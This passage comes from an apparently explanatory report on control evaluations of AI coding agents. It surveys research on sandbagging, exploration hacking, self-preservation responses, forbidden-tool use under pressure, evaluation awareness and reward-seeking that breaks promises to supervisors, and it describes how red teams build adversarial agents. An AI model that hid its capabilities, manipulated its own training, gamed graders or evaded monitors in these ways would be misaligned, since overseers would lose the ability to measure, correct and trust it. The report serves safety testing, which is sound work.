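The same one-demonstration training sometimes raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100 per cent on tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win or draw by repeating the moves in the demonstration. A gain after training could therefore mean that the model was sandbagging, that its original prompt was poor, or that it had learned something from the training.

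Even when a model really is sandbagging, the gain from training can overstate how much capability it was hiding. Oak's password added only 13 points on the hacking challenges, while training added about 35, which gives an $R$ of 2.7. Most of the gain from training was therefore not the capability that the red team had hidden.

Sandbagging may also be rare, which makes detection harder still. Suppose 50 models in 1,000 sandbag, and training on one demonstration raises the score by at least 10 points in 95 per cent of sandbaggers and 20 per cent of honest models. About 48 sandbaggers and 190 honest models would improve that much, so only about one in five of the improved models would be a sandbagger.

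Evaluators who need an upper bound can use the higher score without knowing which explanation is right. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now on removing possible sandbagging by training the model on the task they plan to test.

Detecting sandbagging is still useful. A company that finds its agent was deliberately underperforming learns something serious about the agent's propensities and has reason to doubt its good behaviour in other tests. Developers also need a way to detect sandbagging to confirm that their efforts to remove it are working.

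### Exploration hacking

Good demonstrations aren't always available. For example, perhaps nobody knows the best way for an AI agent to steal records over a two-day run. Redwood also points out that a model might recognise when a text is not its own. It could then imitate demonstrations faithfully during training and go back to underperforming when it generates its own text. To counter this, developers could mix human and model writing irregularly within each demonstration, so that the model can't predict whose words come next.

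The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts and so has some influence over what it learns. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering which actions it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome of the training. A model might do this to hide a dangerous capability or to keep a value that its developers want to change.

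Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts because it works by comparison. In GRPO, the algorithm that Jang and colleagues used, the model attempts each task several times. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the rewards. For a reward of either 0 or 1, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both a success and a failure is

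$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, 57 per cent of groups are informative if $p$ is 10 per cent, but only 0.8 per cent if $p$ is 0.1 per cent. A model that can hold its own success rate that low makes nearly all of the training useless.

Jang and colleagues made versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, that underperformed on chosen tasks. They then tried to recover the skill with reinforcement learning:

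| Task | When it underperformed | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing fast code for graphics processors | Always | No recovery in over 500 training steps |
| Biosecurity questions, multiple choice | Always | One version rose from 25% to over 50%, another stayed flat |
| General programming | When the task showed signs of a safety test | Strongly trained version stayed flat, weakly trained version recovered |
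| Biosecurity questions with a search tool | When the prompt carried an evaluation tag | Accuracy fell on tagged questions and rose on the rest |

On the graphics-processor task, a version the researchers had only instructed to underperform recovered within 100 steps. The search-tool result is the most worrying for evaluators, because the model kept learning wherever it saw no sign of a test. A developer who looked only at untagged questions would have thought the training was working.

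Jang and colleagues' models, which followed a deliberate strategy of underperforming, resisted training better than the password-locked models of 2024. The older models imitated a weak model that sometimes got the answer right, so training could reinforce the correct answers.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct answers rather than its own attempts, undid the resistance quickly. The search-tool version recovered fully on the tagged biosecurity questions after 10 training steps. The programming version took 80 to 100 steps, using demonstrations from a much smaller Qwen model with the poor ones filtered out. A developer may have a weaker model that it trusts to supply such demonstrations. But the researchers describe the experiment as a sense check, because correct demonstrations of a dangerous task may not exist.

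An AI monitor that saw only the finished code and a short justification also reliably distinguished the resisting models from smaller ones that really couldn't do the task. Monitors that read the reasoning could easily tell them apart, because the resisting models wrote openly about their plans to underperform.

Jang and colleagues also found that tasks with several test cases were harder to resist than multiple-choice questions, because different attempts passed different cases and so earned different rewards. The red team could use this with the coding agent by giving it partial credit for finding the right machine, obtaining a login and opening the table, and full credit for getting the records.

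The researchers then tested frontier models that nobody had trained to resist. When told only that they were in reinforcement learning, most models answered honestly, refused, or gave deliberately wrong answers to avoid revealing dangerous information. When the prompt also included a motive and a strategy, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by as much as 58 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. Twelve models also took a virology test in which they could find the same information in files. In 23 per cent of trials with the most information and 18 per cent with the least, they underperformed to avoid being retrained.

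Jang and colleagues conclude that these models could reason about exploration hacking but seldom acted on it unprompted. The 18 per cent figure is somewhat at odds with that conclusion, although the models differed widely and even the sparsest files described the training. Developers have since released more capable models, so a company can no longer rule out sandbagging by arguing that the idea wouldn't occur to its agent. The measured rate would be just as misleading if the agent gave wrong answers out of caution.

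### Changing what happens inside the model

Tan and colleagues tried to restore hidden skill without training, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice science questions. In their account, a sandbagging model's early layers encode an intention to underperform in the running state that each layer reads and adds to, and a later layer uses that intention to choose an answer. Editing the state between those two points should let the model answer honestly.

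They first compare the model's internal state when it answers honestly with its state when it underperforms. The average difference gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1. While the model is underperforming, they change its state $h$ at one layer to

$$h + (t^{*} - h \cdot v)\,v$$

where $t^{*}$ is the average position along $v$ in the honest runs. This resets the state along one direction and leaves the rest alone. An edit made too early fails because later layers can write the intention back, and one made too late fails because the model has already chosen its answer.

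The edit restored most of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs on models that underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The median recovery was 96 per cent. The edit failed in all 15 runs on models locked by circuit breaking, a tougher method in which many layers change the whole internal state at once. Another technique fully restored those models' accuracy. The researchers stored the traces that the unlocking password leaves in the model's attention, then inserted them into runs without the password. A wrong password in the same format worked as well as the right one.

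Both techniques need something a real evaluator may not have. The edit requires a situation in which the model is known to answer honestly, and the other technique requires at least a rough idea of the password. If the coding agent held back on theft in every situation the red team could think of, they would have no honest run to copy.

A cruder approach, which needs neither, is to add random noise to a model's weights. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) explores this method, which can disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the skill. Taylor and colleagues report that the best noise level roughly doubled the scores of models they had told to underperform. For Cedar and Oak, it raised scores by an average of 9 per cent on tests where they were sandbagging and 4 per cent where they weren't, a difference too small to rely on. Noise temporarily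 improved Jang and colleagues' models but recovered little from the locked models that Niyigaba and colleagues tested.

### Engineered and natural underperformance

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately made to underperform. Such models may be easier to fix than one that learned to sandbag on its own, whose behaviour might depend on context in more complicated ways than a password rule does. Researchers also often train in the hidden skill just before locking it, which may make it easier to recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models to be locked from the beginning, unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still not many. A model with a real motive to sandbag could also perform well whenever it recognised training and hold back elsewhere.

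In other ways the engineered models may be harder to deal with. Cedar didn't need to reason about when to underperform, so its written reasoning showed no sign of it. A model that decides for itself has to work out which tasks to fail and how badly, and a monitor might catch it doing so. In a trial round before the main auditing game, a model that had learned from examples of instructed underperformance sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Underperformance that arises from context can also be fragile. In one set-up in the noise-injection study, a model with no assigned goal underperformed on mathematics problems, but did its best again when the researchers deleted a phrase saying that its answers were being monitored.

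The engineered models therefore probably make removal look easier than it will be, and may make detection look harder than it is with current models. Neither guess is well tested, since Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few natural cases for comparison. A locked model is most useful for ruling methods out. If a red team's method can't recover a skill that the company hid on purpose, there is little reason to trust it to recover one that a model might be hiding on its own.

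### An order of checks

For the coding agent, evaluators could start with the cheap checks and go on to the ones that the bound depends on:

1. Compare the agent's scores across tasks and with earlier models, and have a monitor search its reasoning for plans to underperform. This may catch clumsy sandbagging, but a clean result proves little.
2. Test the elicitation method on a locked copy of the agent. Someone outside the red team should lock the copy on theft tasks only and keep the password. The red team should also receive an ordinary copy without being told which is which. If $R$ is well below 1, improve the method before going further.
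3. Fine-tune the real agent on correct demonstrations of the theft itself, even if the first check found nothing. Include every type of theft in the test, use the best demonstrations available, and repeat the training several times. Measure the result on tasks that the agent hasn't seen.
4. If good demonstrations don't exist, fine-tune on mediocre ones and continue with reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues often reached high scores faster this way than with reinforcement learning alone. Give partial credit, and treat a flat learning curve as a warning. Plot results separately for prompts that look like tests and prompts that don't.
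5. Try probes, noise and internal edits as a second line of evidence. Check each one first on a copy of the agent that has instructions to underperform, as the blue team did with its probes. That check led it to discard a probe that didn't work on Oak.
6. Run the control evaluation with the strongest version of the agent that any of these steps produced. If its success rate is far above the original agent's, investigate why, but don't wait for an explanation before using the higher figure.
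7. If the agent could still be holding back, let people or another capable model plan the attacks and leave the agent only the steps it demonstrably can do. Widen the safety margin as well.

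## Measuring and reproducing the worst propensities

By now the red team has a coding agent that can steal the fake records and, as far as anyone can tell, isn't holding back. The team still has to decide how the agent should attack. The agent might take the records on its first day, for example, or wait a month for a careless reviewer. Since the test assumes an attempt in every run, the red team needs to know what the misbehaviour looks like and which situations bring it out, but not how often the agent would misbehave by itself. Evaluators therefore measure the unprompted model first, then build the worst behaviour they find into the version that attacks the containment.

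### Changing one condition at a time

The AI Security Institute's *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", which means acting on its own initiative in a way that people would disapprove of. In one, the model is an assistant that picks out the Slack messages a chief executive needs to see, and it misbehaves if it suppresses a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, the model is a spam filter and can misbehave by dismissing a security alert as spam.

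The researchers varied 12 conditions independently of one another. They called six of them strategic, because a model that was working out how to get its way ought to care about them:

- whether the model's instructions give it a goal
- whether its values conflict with what the people around it want
- whether someone threatens to replace or restrict it
- whether people seem likely to review its actions
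- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its written reasoning is supposedly private

The other six were instructions to avoid actions people would object to, instructions about acting independently, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the labels around the model's reasoning.

For each run the researchers drew the settings at random. They collected 628,653 runs and fitted a logistic regression:

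$$P(\text{misbehaviour}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}))}}$$

Here $b$ is a baseline for one model in one workplace, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the amount that condition $i$ adds at its current setting. Each condition multiplies the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by $e^{c_i}$. If the coding agent takes a customer record in 1 per cent of ordinary runs, a goal conflict that triples the odds and a missing permission that doubles them would together raise the rate to about 5.7 per cent.

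The four conditions with the largest effects were a stated goal, a goal conflict, freedom to act independently, and an explicit instruction not to do what people would object to. When a goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour 92 per cent of the time. Threats had the expected effect less consistently, and perceived oversight less consistently still. Overall, the strategic conditions explained about as much of the behaviour as the other conditions did.

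The models' behaviour depended only slightly on whether misbehaving would achieve anything. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, although they admit that the scenarios conveyed this condition more subtly than they conveyed threats. If the finding is right, a red team that copied the models' default misbehaviour would build a careless adversary, which is easier to stop than one that checks whether its attack will work.

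The 12 conditions have about 7.4 million possible combinations. The formula makes the search manageable by assuming that each condition multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the others are, so evaluators can predict the worst combination without running it. But this assumption rules out interactions like the one that made patience and secrecy so dangerous together in the earlier example. Evaluators should run the predicted worst combination, along with a few others they have reason to fear, to check the prediction.

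They should also read the transcripts. Goal conflict had a particularly large effect on the Claude 4.5 models, mostly in a workplace scenario where an employee asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. The models often didn't send it. The researchers found that the models were asking the employee for clarification first, which may have been a benign response to a tense situation.

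Varying the conditions is a much better way to learn why a model misbehaved than asking it. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models a choice between checking safety evidence and deploying a system immediately. The models nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected value, yet raising the stated probability of a problem from 10 to 70 per cent changed how often they checked by at most 21 percentage points. The severity of the potential harm mattered far more. OpenAI's o3 checked 15 per cent of the time when the harm was negligible and 89 per cent when it was high.

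### Circular analysis

When Järviniemi and colleagues first ran their scenarios, they typically saw no misbehaviour. They had to adjust the scenarios until some appeared, a practice they believe is common in the field. Tuning a scenario until a model misbehaves is a reasonable way to show that a safeguard can fail, but treating the resulting misbehaviour as evidence of a general tendency is circular analysis.

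Suppose evaluators threaten the coding agent with replacement to see whether it will steal records. It steals nothing, so they write 20 versions of the scenario, run each 100 times, and keep the one with the most thefts. If the true theft rate is 1 per cent in every version, the chance that at least one version will show three or more thefts is 81 per cent. Suppose the version they keep shows three. The evaluators then remove the threat from that version, run it another 100 times and see one theft. The threat had no effect, but the comparison makes it look as though it tripled the rate.

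Tuning the scenario can contribute as well as luck. If someone tuned it with the threat in place, it may depend on details of wording that happen to work with the threat, so almost any change would weaken the effect. Removing an irrelevant paragraph might have reduced the thefts as much as removing the threat did.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen settings of the 12 conditions and randomly chosen models. They kept an adjustment only if it raised misbehaviour on average, not just in the configuration where they most expected to see it. Evaluators can also discard the runs they used for tuning, collect new ones, and report how many versions they threw away. These steps don't make the scenarios typical of real work. The researchers say that they optimised their environments to produce misbehaviour, and that it is unclear how well the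 results carry over to more natural settings.

A tuned scenario is still a good source of ideas for a red team. If the agent once hid a theft by describing it as routine testing, the adversary should be able to do the same, even if the evaluators had to try many versions of the scenario before they saw the behavior.

### Adding pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) addressed the rarity of misbehaviour by applying pressure in fixed steps. The benchmark gave 12 models a task and two simulated tools for finishing it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions said both tools would achieve the same result, prohibited the harmful one, and explained the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the model learned that the error wasn't its own fault. The model could then keep trying, give up, or use the harmful tool.

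If the model held out, it received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. The messages applied one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the model, offers of power, or weaker oversight. The benchmark pairs each of its 979 scenarios with each kind of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources).

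| | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The figures are the share of tasks in which a model used the forbidden tool at least once. The last column is perhaps the most useful to a red team. Several models became far more willing to use the tool when it was renamed, even though its function and the warning against it stayed the same. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, they answered "no" in more than 99 per cent of cases.

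The rise under pressure is harder to interpret because a model under full pressure went through up to 13 rounds, compared with one round in the no-pressure condition, and a single use of the forbidden tool in any round counted as misbehaviour. A model with a constant 5 per cent chance of using the tool in each round would have a 49 per cent chance of using it at least once in 13 rounds, even if the pressure had no effect. Some models misbehaved mostly in the first step after a new message, which suggests that the messages mattered. A comparison with a control group that received 12 neutral reminders would have shown how much they mattered.

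Since the safe tool never worked, the benchmark is a stress test, and it also can't measure how often a model would choose the harmful tool when it had a working alternative. An equivalent test for the coding agent would include a bug it can't reproduce without a customer's record, a test database that is always down, and a manager who writes every ten minutes.

Petrova and Burden (2026) aimed for more natural situations in *Pressure Reveals Character*. Their 904 scenarios cover 37 behaviours, from honesty to resisting shutdown, and in many of them a simulated user becomes more insistent over several turns. People with experience of AI rated a sample of 100 scenarios at 4.10 out of 5 for realism overall, and 3.86 for how likely they were to occur in real use.

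Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses of 24 models from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. The pass rate ranged from 90.0 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 42.8 per cent for Mistral Large 3. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, with self-preservation as the main exception. This pattern helps a company choose between models, but it doesn't identify a model's worst tendency, because a model with a high average can still have one serious weakness.

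On 50 conversations, the AI grader's scores correlated strongly with those of human raters (0.84), but the grader and the raters rarely agreed on which of a scenario's listed faults the model had shown (0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). A company could trust such a grader to flag bad conversations, but a person should read them before the red team decides what the adversary should imitate.

### Unwilling or unable?

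A weak model can look well behaved because it misses or bungles its opportunities to misbehave. In an invented example, agent A takes a customer record twice in 1,000 everyday runs and agent B takes one ten times, so B looks five times worse. Evaluators then instruct both agents to find the records, and A succeeds in 10 per cent of runs while B succeeds in 90 per cent. If those rates also hold for everyday work, A had about 100 opportunities to take a record and took 2 per cent of them, while B had about 900 and took 1.1 per cent. Agent A is therefore more inclined to steal, and a better search tool could make it more dangerous than B.

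One way to separate propensity from capability is to make misbehaving easy. In *PropensityBench* the harmful tool needs no inputs, so any model that can call a tool can call that one. Capability still has some influence, because the model has to gather inputs before it can use the safe tool. A model that is bad at gathering information might choose the harmful tool because it is simpler.

Across 12 models, Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on a public chat leaderboard. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.6, and a chat rating is weak evidence of skill with tools.

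Comparing a model with itself is usually better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several such comparisons in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. To measure sandbagging, they asked the same questions under two prompts, one describing a monitored evaluation and the other describing unmonitored use. A model that doesn't know the answer fails both times, so a gap between the two scores suggests that the model is holding back. To measure self-preservation, they found dilemmas on which a model always gave the same answer, changed them so that this answer would threaten the model's survival, and counted how often it switched.

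Huang and colleagues' framework tries to predict loss of control, meaning that an AI system operates beyond people's ability to stop it. They ran 29 tasks to score 13 aspects of a model's behaviour, grouped into misaligned motive ($M$), harm-enabling capability ($C$) and monitoring evasion ($E$), and multiplied the three group averages:

$$\text{LoC} = M \times C \times E$$

The product is low if any one factor is low. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 across 13 models. Turning on extended reasoning in three Qwen models raised their motive scores by 18 to 33 per cent, so evaluators should measure propensities at the reasoning setting the company will use. Most models were good at recognising monitoring (0.71 on average) but much less inclined to sabotage it (0.21).

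To test the score, Huang and colleagues built 400 simulated cases and counted a failure when a model both completed a harmful objective and got past an AI monitor. The score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' failure rates. This is impressive for tests that take few resources to run, but with 13 models the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. When they compared models on individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57.

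The failure rate also mixes obedience with the model's own motives. In one of the paper's sample cases, the instructions explicitly order the covert act, so a model that fails has shown obedience and skill but may have no motive of its own. This matters little for a control evaluation, which tests what a model would do with a bad motive, but it does matter if a company wants to use the score to estimate how often its agent would misbehave unprompted. For a control evaluation, $M$ is useful mainly for choosing which motive to reproduce.

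### When the model knows it is a test

All of these measurements are reliable only if a model behaves in tests as it would in deployment. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias the results in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The most thorough recent measurement is *EvalDetectBench*, by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026). They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model answered up to five differently worded questions about every transcript, and its score for the transcript was the share of its answers that were "evaluation". A model that guessed would have a 0.5 probability of scoring a randomly chosen evaluation transcript higher than a randomly chosen real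 one. The measured probabilities ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6.

In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable models, so a company should expect its current agent to score at least as high.

These figures measure whether a model can identify a test when asked. A model that can do so might never wonder about it unprompted, and might not act differently if it did. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness. They assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

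Models often mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues saw the Claude 4.5 models do so at high rates in many of the study's workplaces. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. When a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it is unaware of the test, because it can recognise a test without writing about it.

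It is also unclear how to keep models from recognizing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues expected long, explicit discussions of threats and goal conflicts to reveal that their scenarios were tests, but removing either would have at most halved the odds that a model mentioned being tested. Adding realistic clutter helped slightly with some models but had no clear effect overall.

A company could at least measure how recognisable its own tests are by mixing a few hundred transcripts from its propensity tests with as many from the agent's real work, then asking the agent to sort them. The transcripts should all come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that the model that produced a transcript affects how realistic it seems. In one comparison, every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. If the agent sorts the transcripts well, the company should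 give little weight to its good behaviour in those tests. Bad behaviour is still informative, although a model that thinks it is in a game may behave worse than it would in real work.

In the control evaluation itself, the main danger is that the agent treats the attack as a game and doesn't try very hard.

### Models that side with their grader

Evaluation awareness matters more if a model aims for a high score. Reinforcement learning with an automated grader might teach a model to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. A model that learned either one would behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

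Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, studied checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different stages) from a training run of o3 that included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained both further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other the reverse.

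Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its word when it thought the grader wanted honesty and usually broke it otherwise, even though it had learned each time that the company's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader did. The gap in how often it kept its word under the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test on falsifying reports showed the same pattern.

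The researchers also ran a version with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. The results changed much less during training when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, so the models weren't simply becoming better at absorbing documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

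o3 is an old model by now, and OpenAI never released these checkpoints, so the percentages don't describe any product. The direction is what should worry evaluators, because developers have continued to expand reinforcement learning. A related experiment suggests that training on flawed tasks makes the problem worse. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original.

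If the coding agent is a reward-seeker, it may have behaved well in testing only because it believed the evaluators were scoring honesty. At work, it might take a customer's record because it believes it is being scored on passing the company's automated tests. This motive is realistic and convenient for the red team to reproduce, because an agent that wants a high score may attack the containment wholeheartedly if the red team makes clear that reaching the records earns one.

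### Building the adversary

A red team can put a bad propensity into the test by instructing the agent, by training a model organism, or by having people play the agent's part. Very little published work compares the three directly, so the entries below are mostly judgements from how each method works:

| Method | Realism | Cost | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct the agent | The real agent with an artificial motive | Hours of prompt writing, then only computing | Refusal, half-hearted or theatrical role-play |
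| Train a model organism | The motive persists without a prompt | Training data, computing and checks, repeated for each new version | Weakly learned trait, lost capability |
| People play the agent | Good planning, but unlike the agent in speed and style | Skilled labour for every run | Fatigue, too few runs, giveaways that the real agent would avoid |

Instructing the agent is the natural place to start. The prompt can describe what the agent wants and let it choose how to get it, which avoids exaggerating one trait. Half-hearted role-play can be hard to detect, because an agent that tries the obvious route once, is refused and reports failure looks much like an agent that the containment stopped. Theatrical role-play is just as misleading, because an agent that thinks it is playing a villain may write about its plan in a log that the company monitors.

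Evaluators can check for a lack of effort by giving the agent an equivalent but harmless task. They might replace the customer records with a harmless code word, keep every safeguard in place, and present the task as a puzzle. If the agent gets the code word in 12 runs of 100 but the records in only 3, the containment didn't cause the difference. The company should then use the higher success rate until the red team has found a better prompt.

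An instructed agent is also likely to mention its instructions in its reasoning. If a monitor reads that reasoning, phrases like "the red team wants me to" give it an advantage it won't have in real use. The evaluators could hide such phrases from the monitor, but they would have to leave the real signs of a plan visible.

A model organism avoids this problem because the motive is in its weights. Højmark and colleagues built three, each trained to please a different authority. They instructed gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of the authority, kept only the runs in which it did so, had the model rewrite its reasoning so that the motive seemed to be its own, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the edited runs. A red team could do the same with runs in which the coding agent tried to get the records.

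Training doesn't always instil the intended trait. The organism that was supposed to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and training had only partly overcome this. Højmark and colleagues knew which organism was weak because they had tested all three on tasks held back from training and had questioned them directly. A red team that skips such checks could report that containment stopped a model intent on stealing, when its organism had little inclination to steal.

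Training can also damage the agent's skills, as helpful-only training sometimes does. The red team can check for this on the open practice network. If the best version of the agent got the records in 40 of 50 attempts there and the organism gets them in only 30, the organism has probably lost some ability. The red team can then mix ordinary coding work into the training data and try again, or it can let the organism decide when to attack and what to take, and have the more capable version carry out the attack.

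*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines an easier alternative to training. Evaluators start a model partway through a transcript in which it appears to have misbehaved already, and see whether it continues misbehaving or admits to it. For the coding agent, the transcript might show that it has copied one customer's record. The method needs only a well-written history. It fails if the model notices that the history isn't its own, so evaluators should build the transcript from runs of the same agent.

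People are most valuable as planners, because they can learn how the company works, debate which engineer is likely to be careless, and learn from each failed attempt. They are poorly suited to carrying out the plans in the agent's place. At two hours a run, 300 runs would take 600 hours of skilled work, and no person types commands at the agent's speed or in its style. A log monitor tuned to the agent's usual behavior might flag the human's runs because of these differences, which would make the containment look better than it is. The red team can instead have people write the plans and the agent carry them out.

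These methods fail in different ways, so a company with the resources should use more than one. If the instructed agent reaches the records in 3 runs of 100, the model organism in 5, and the agent following human plans in 9, the company should base its risk estimate on the 9. It should also identify which strategies in the human plans the agent didn't produce itself, because the next version of the agent may produce them.

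## Running the test and calculating an upper bound

Once the adversaries are built, the evaluators start each run by restoring the test machines, loading fake records, and giving the coding agent a bug report it hasn't seen. The agent then has as long as it would have at work, while the log monitor watches and the engineer handles its requests. Evaluators should record whether the run ended with the agent reaching the records, the company catching it, or neither.

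An engineer who knew that every run was an attack would read every request with suspicion. The evaluators therefore scatter the attacks among a much larger number of honest runs and don't tell the engineer which are which. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a procedure for authorising AI systems in which human review gets credit only after it has been tested with planted errors and a realistic workload. Nobody has yet validated the whole procedure, but this part is sensible.

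### Four arms

The evaluators run the agent in four arms, which are groups of runs that differ only in the agent's capability and propensities. With default capability, the agent has its everyday prompts and tools, and with elicited capability it has everything the red team could add. With default propensities it simply gets bug reports, and with the worst propensities it has the adversary's motive. The containment is the same throughout. Here are some invented results:

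| Capability | Propensities | Reached the records | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| Elicited | Default | 1 of 300 | 1.6% |
| Default | Worst | 6 of 300 | 3.9% |
| Elicited | Worst | 21 of 300 | 9.9% |

The last column gives the highest success rate that still fits the result at 95 per cent confidence.

Changing only the motive raises the success rate from 0 to 2 per cent, which is roughly how often today's agent could succeed with today's tools if it turned hostile. Changing only the capability adds a single success. That could easily be chance, but somebody should read the transcript because the agent reached the records without being told to.

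When the agent is already hostile, better elicitation raises its success rate from 2 to 7 per cent. Much of the containment's apparent strength in the third arm therefore came from the agent's lack of skill, and a software update could remove that protection. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports, for example, that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved about 33 per cent of a set of programming tasks with a simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent with the best public one.

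Only the fourth arm gives the bound the company needs. The upper bounds from the other three arms are all below the 7 per cent measured in the fourth. Those bounds are correct for an agent that keeps its default skill or its default motives, but the company can't guarantee that its agent will keep either. Adding the separate effects of motive and capability gives only 2.3 per cent, which is also too low.

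The arms are comparable only if they measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Red teams make a similar mistake when they compare the best of many attempts with a single attempt. All four arms therefore need the same tasks, time limit, number of live attempts and grading rules.

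It is also hard to change an agent's capability without changing its propensities. Fine-tuning an agent on theft makes it better at stealing and may make it more inclined to steal. In the second arm, evaluators should instead use better tools, prompts and general training.

To see how much the containment contributes, evaluators also need runs with the inner safeguards switched off. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, harm follows in 12 of 40 runs without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The raw rates differ by a factor of 24. But the low end of the confidence interval for the rate without the safeguard is only about 2.4 times the high end of the interval for the rate with it, so the results support a reduction of only about that much.

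### Choosing the adversary and scoring it

The red team's best candidate, the agent following human plans, had reached the records in 9 of 100 runs. Its success rate on the fresh tasks in the table was 7 per cent. A score chosen as the best of several often falls when the test is repeated.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) measured this effect on public benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to 0.73 points.

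Evaluators who score only the winner on fresh tasks may have picked the second-best adversary because the best one was unlucky. They can reduce this risk by scoring two or three finalists on fresh tasks and using the highest of their upper bounds. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the bound for the truly strongest finalist has at least a 95 per cent chance of covering its success rate, and the highest bound can't be lower than that one.

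Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, likewise freeze a shortlist before scoring it. They split a separate pool of tasks many times, use one part of each split to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and average the results. A control evaluation would need to modify this method, because the default settings give an adversary that succeeds 9 per cent of the time hardly more weight than one that succeeds 3 per cent of the time. The result would be close to the average success rate across the adversaries, but the company needs the success rate of the worst one.

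Fresh tasks matter most after the company has repaired its safeguards. Suppose it reads the transcripts of the 21 successful thefts and closes the gaps they reveal. If the evaluators reused the same tasks, the new containment would look better than it is. The red team should have time to use practice tasks to look for new attacks, and the evaluators should then score the result on tasks that neither side has seen.

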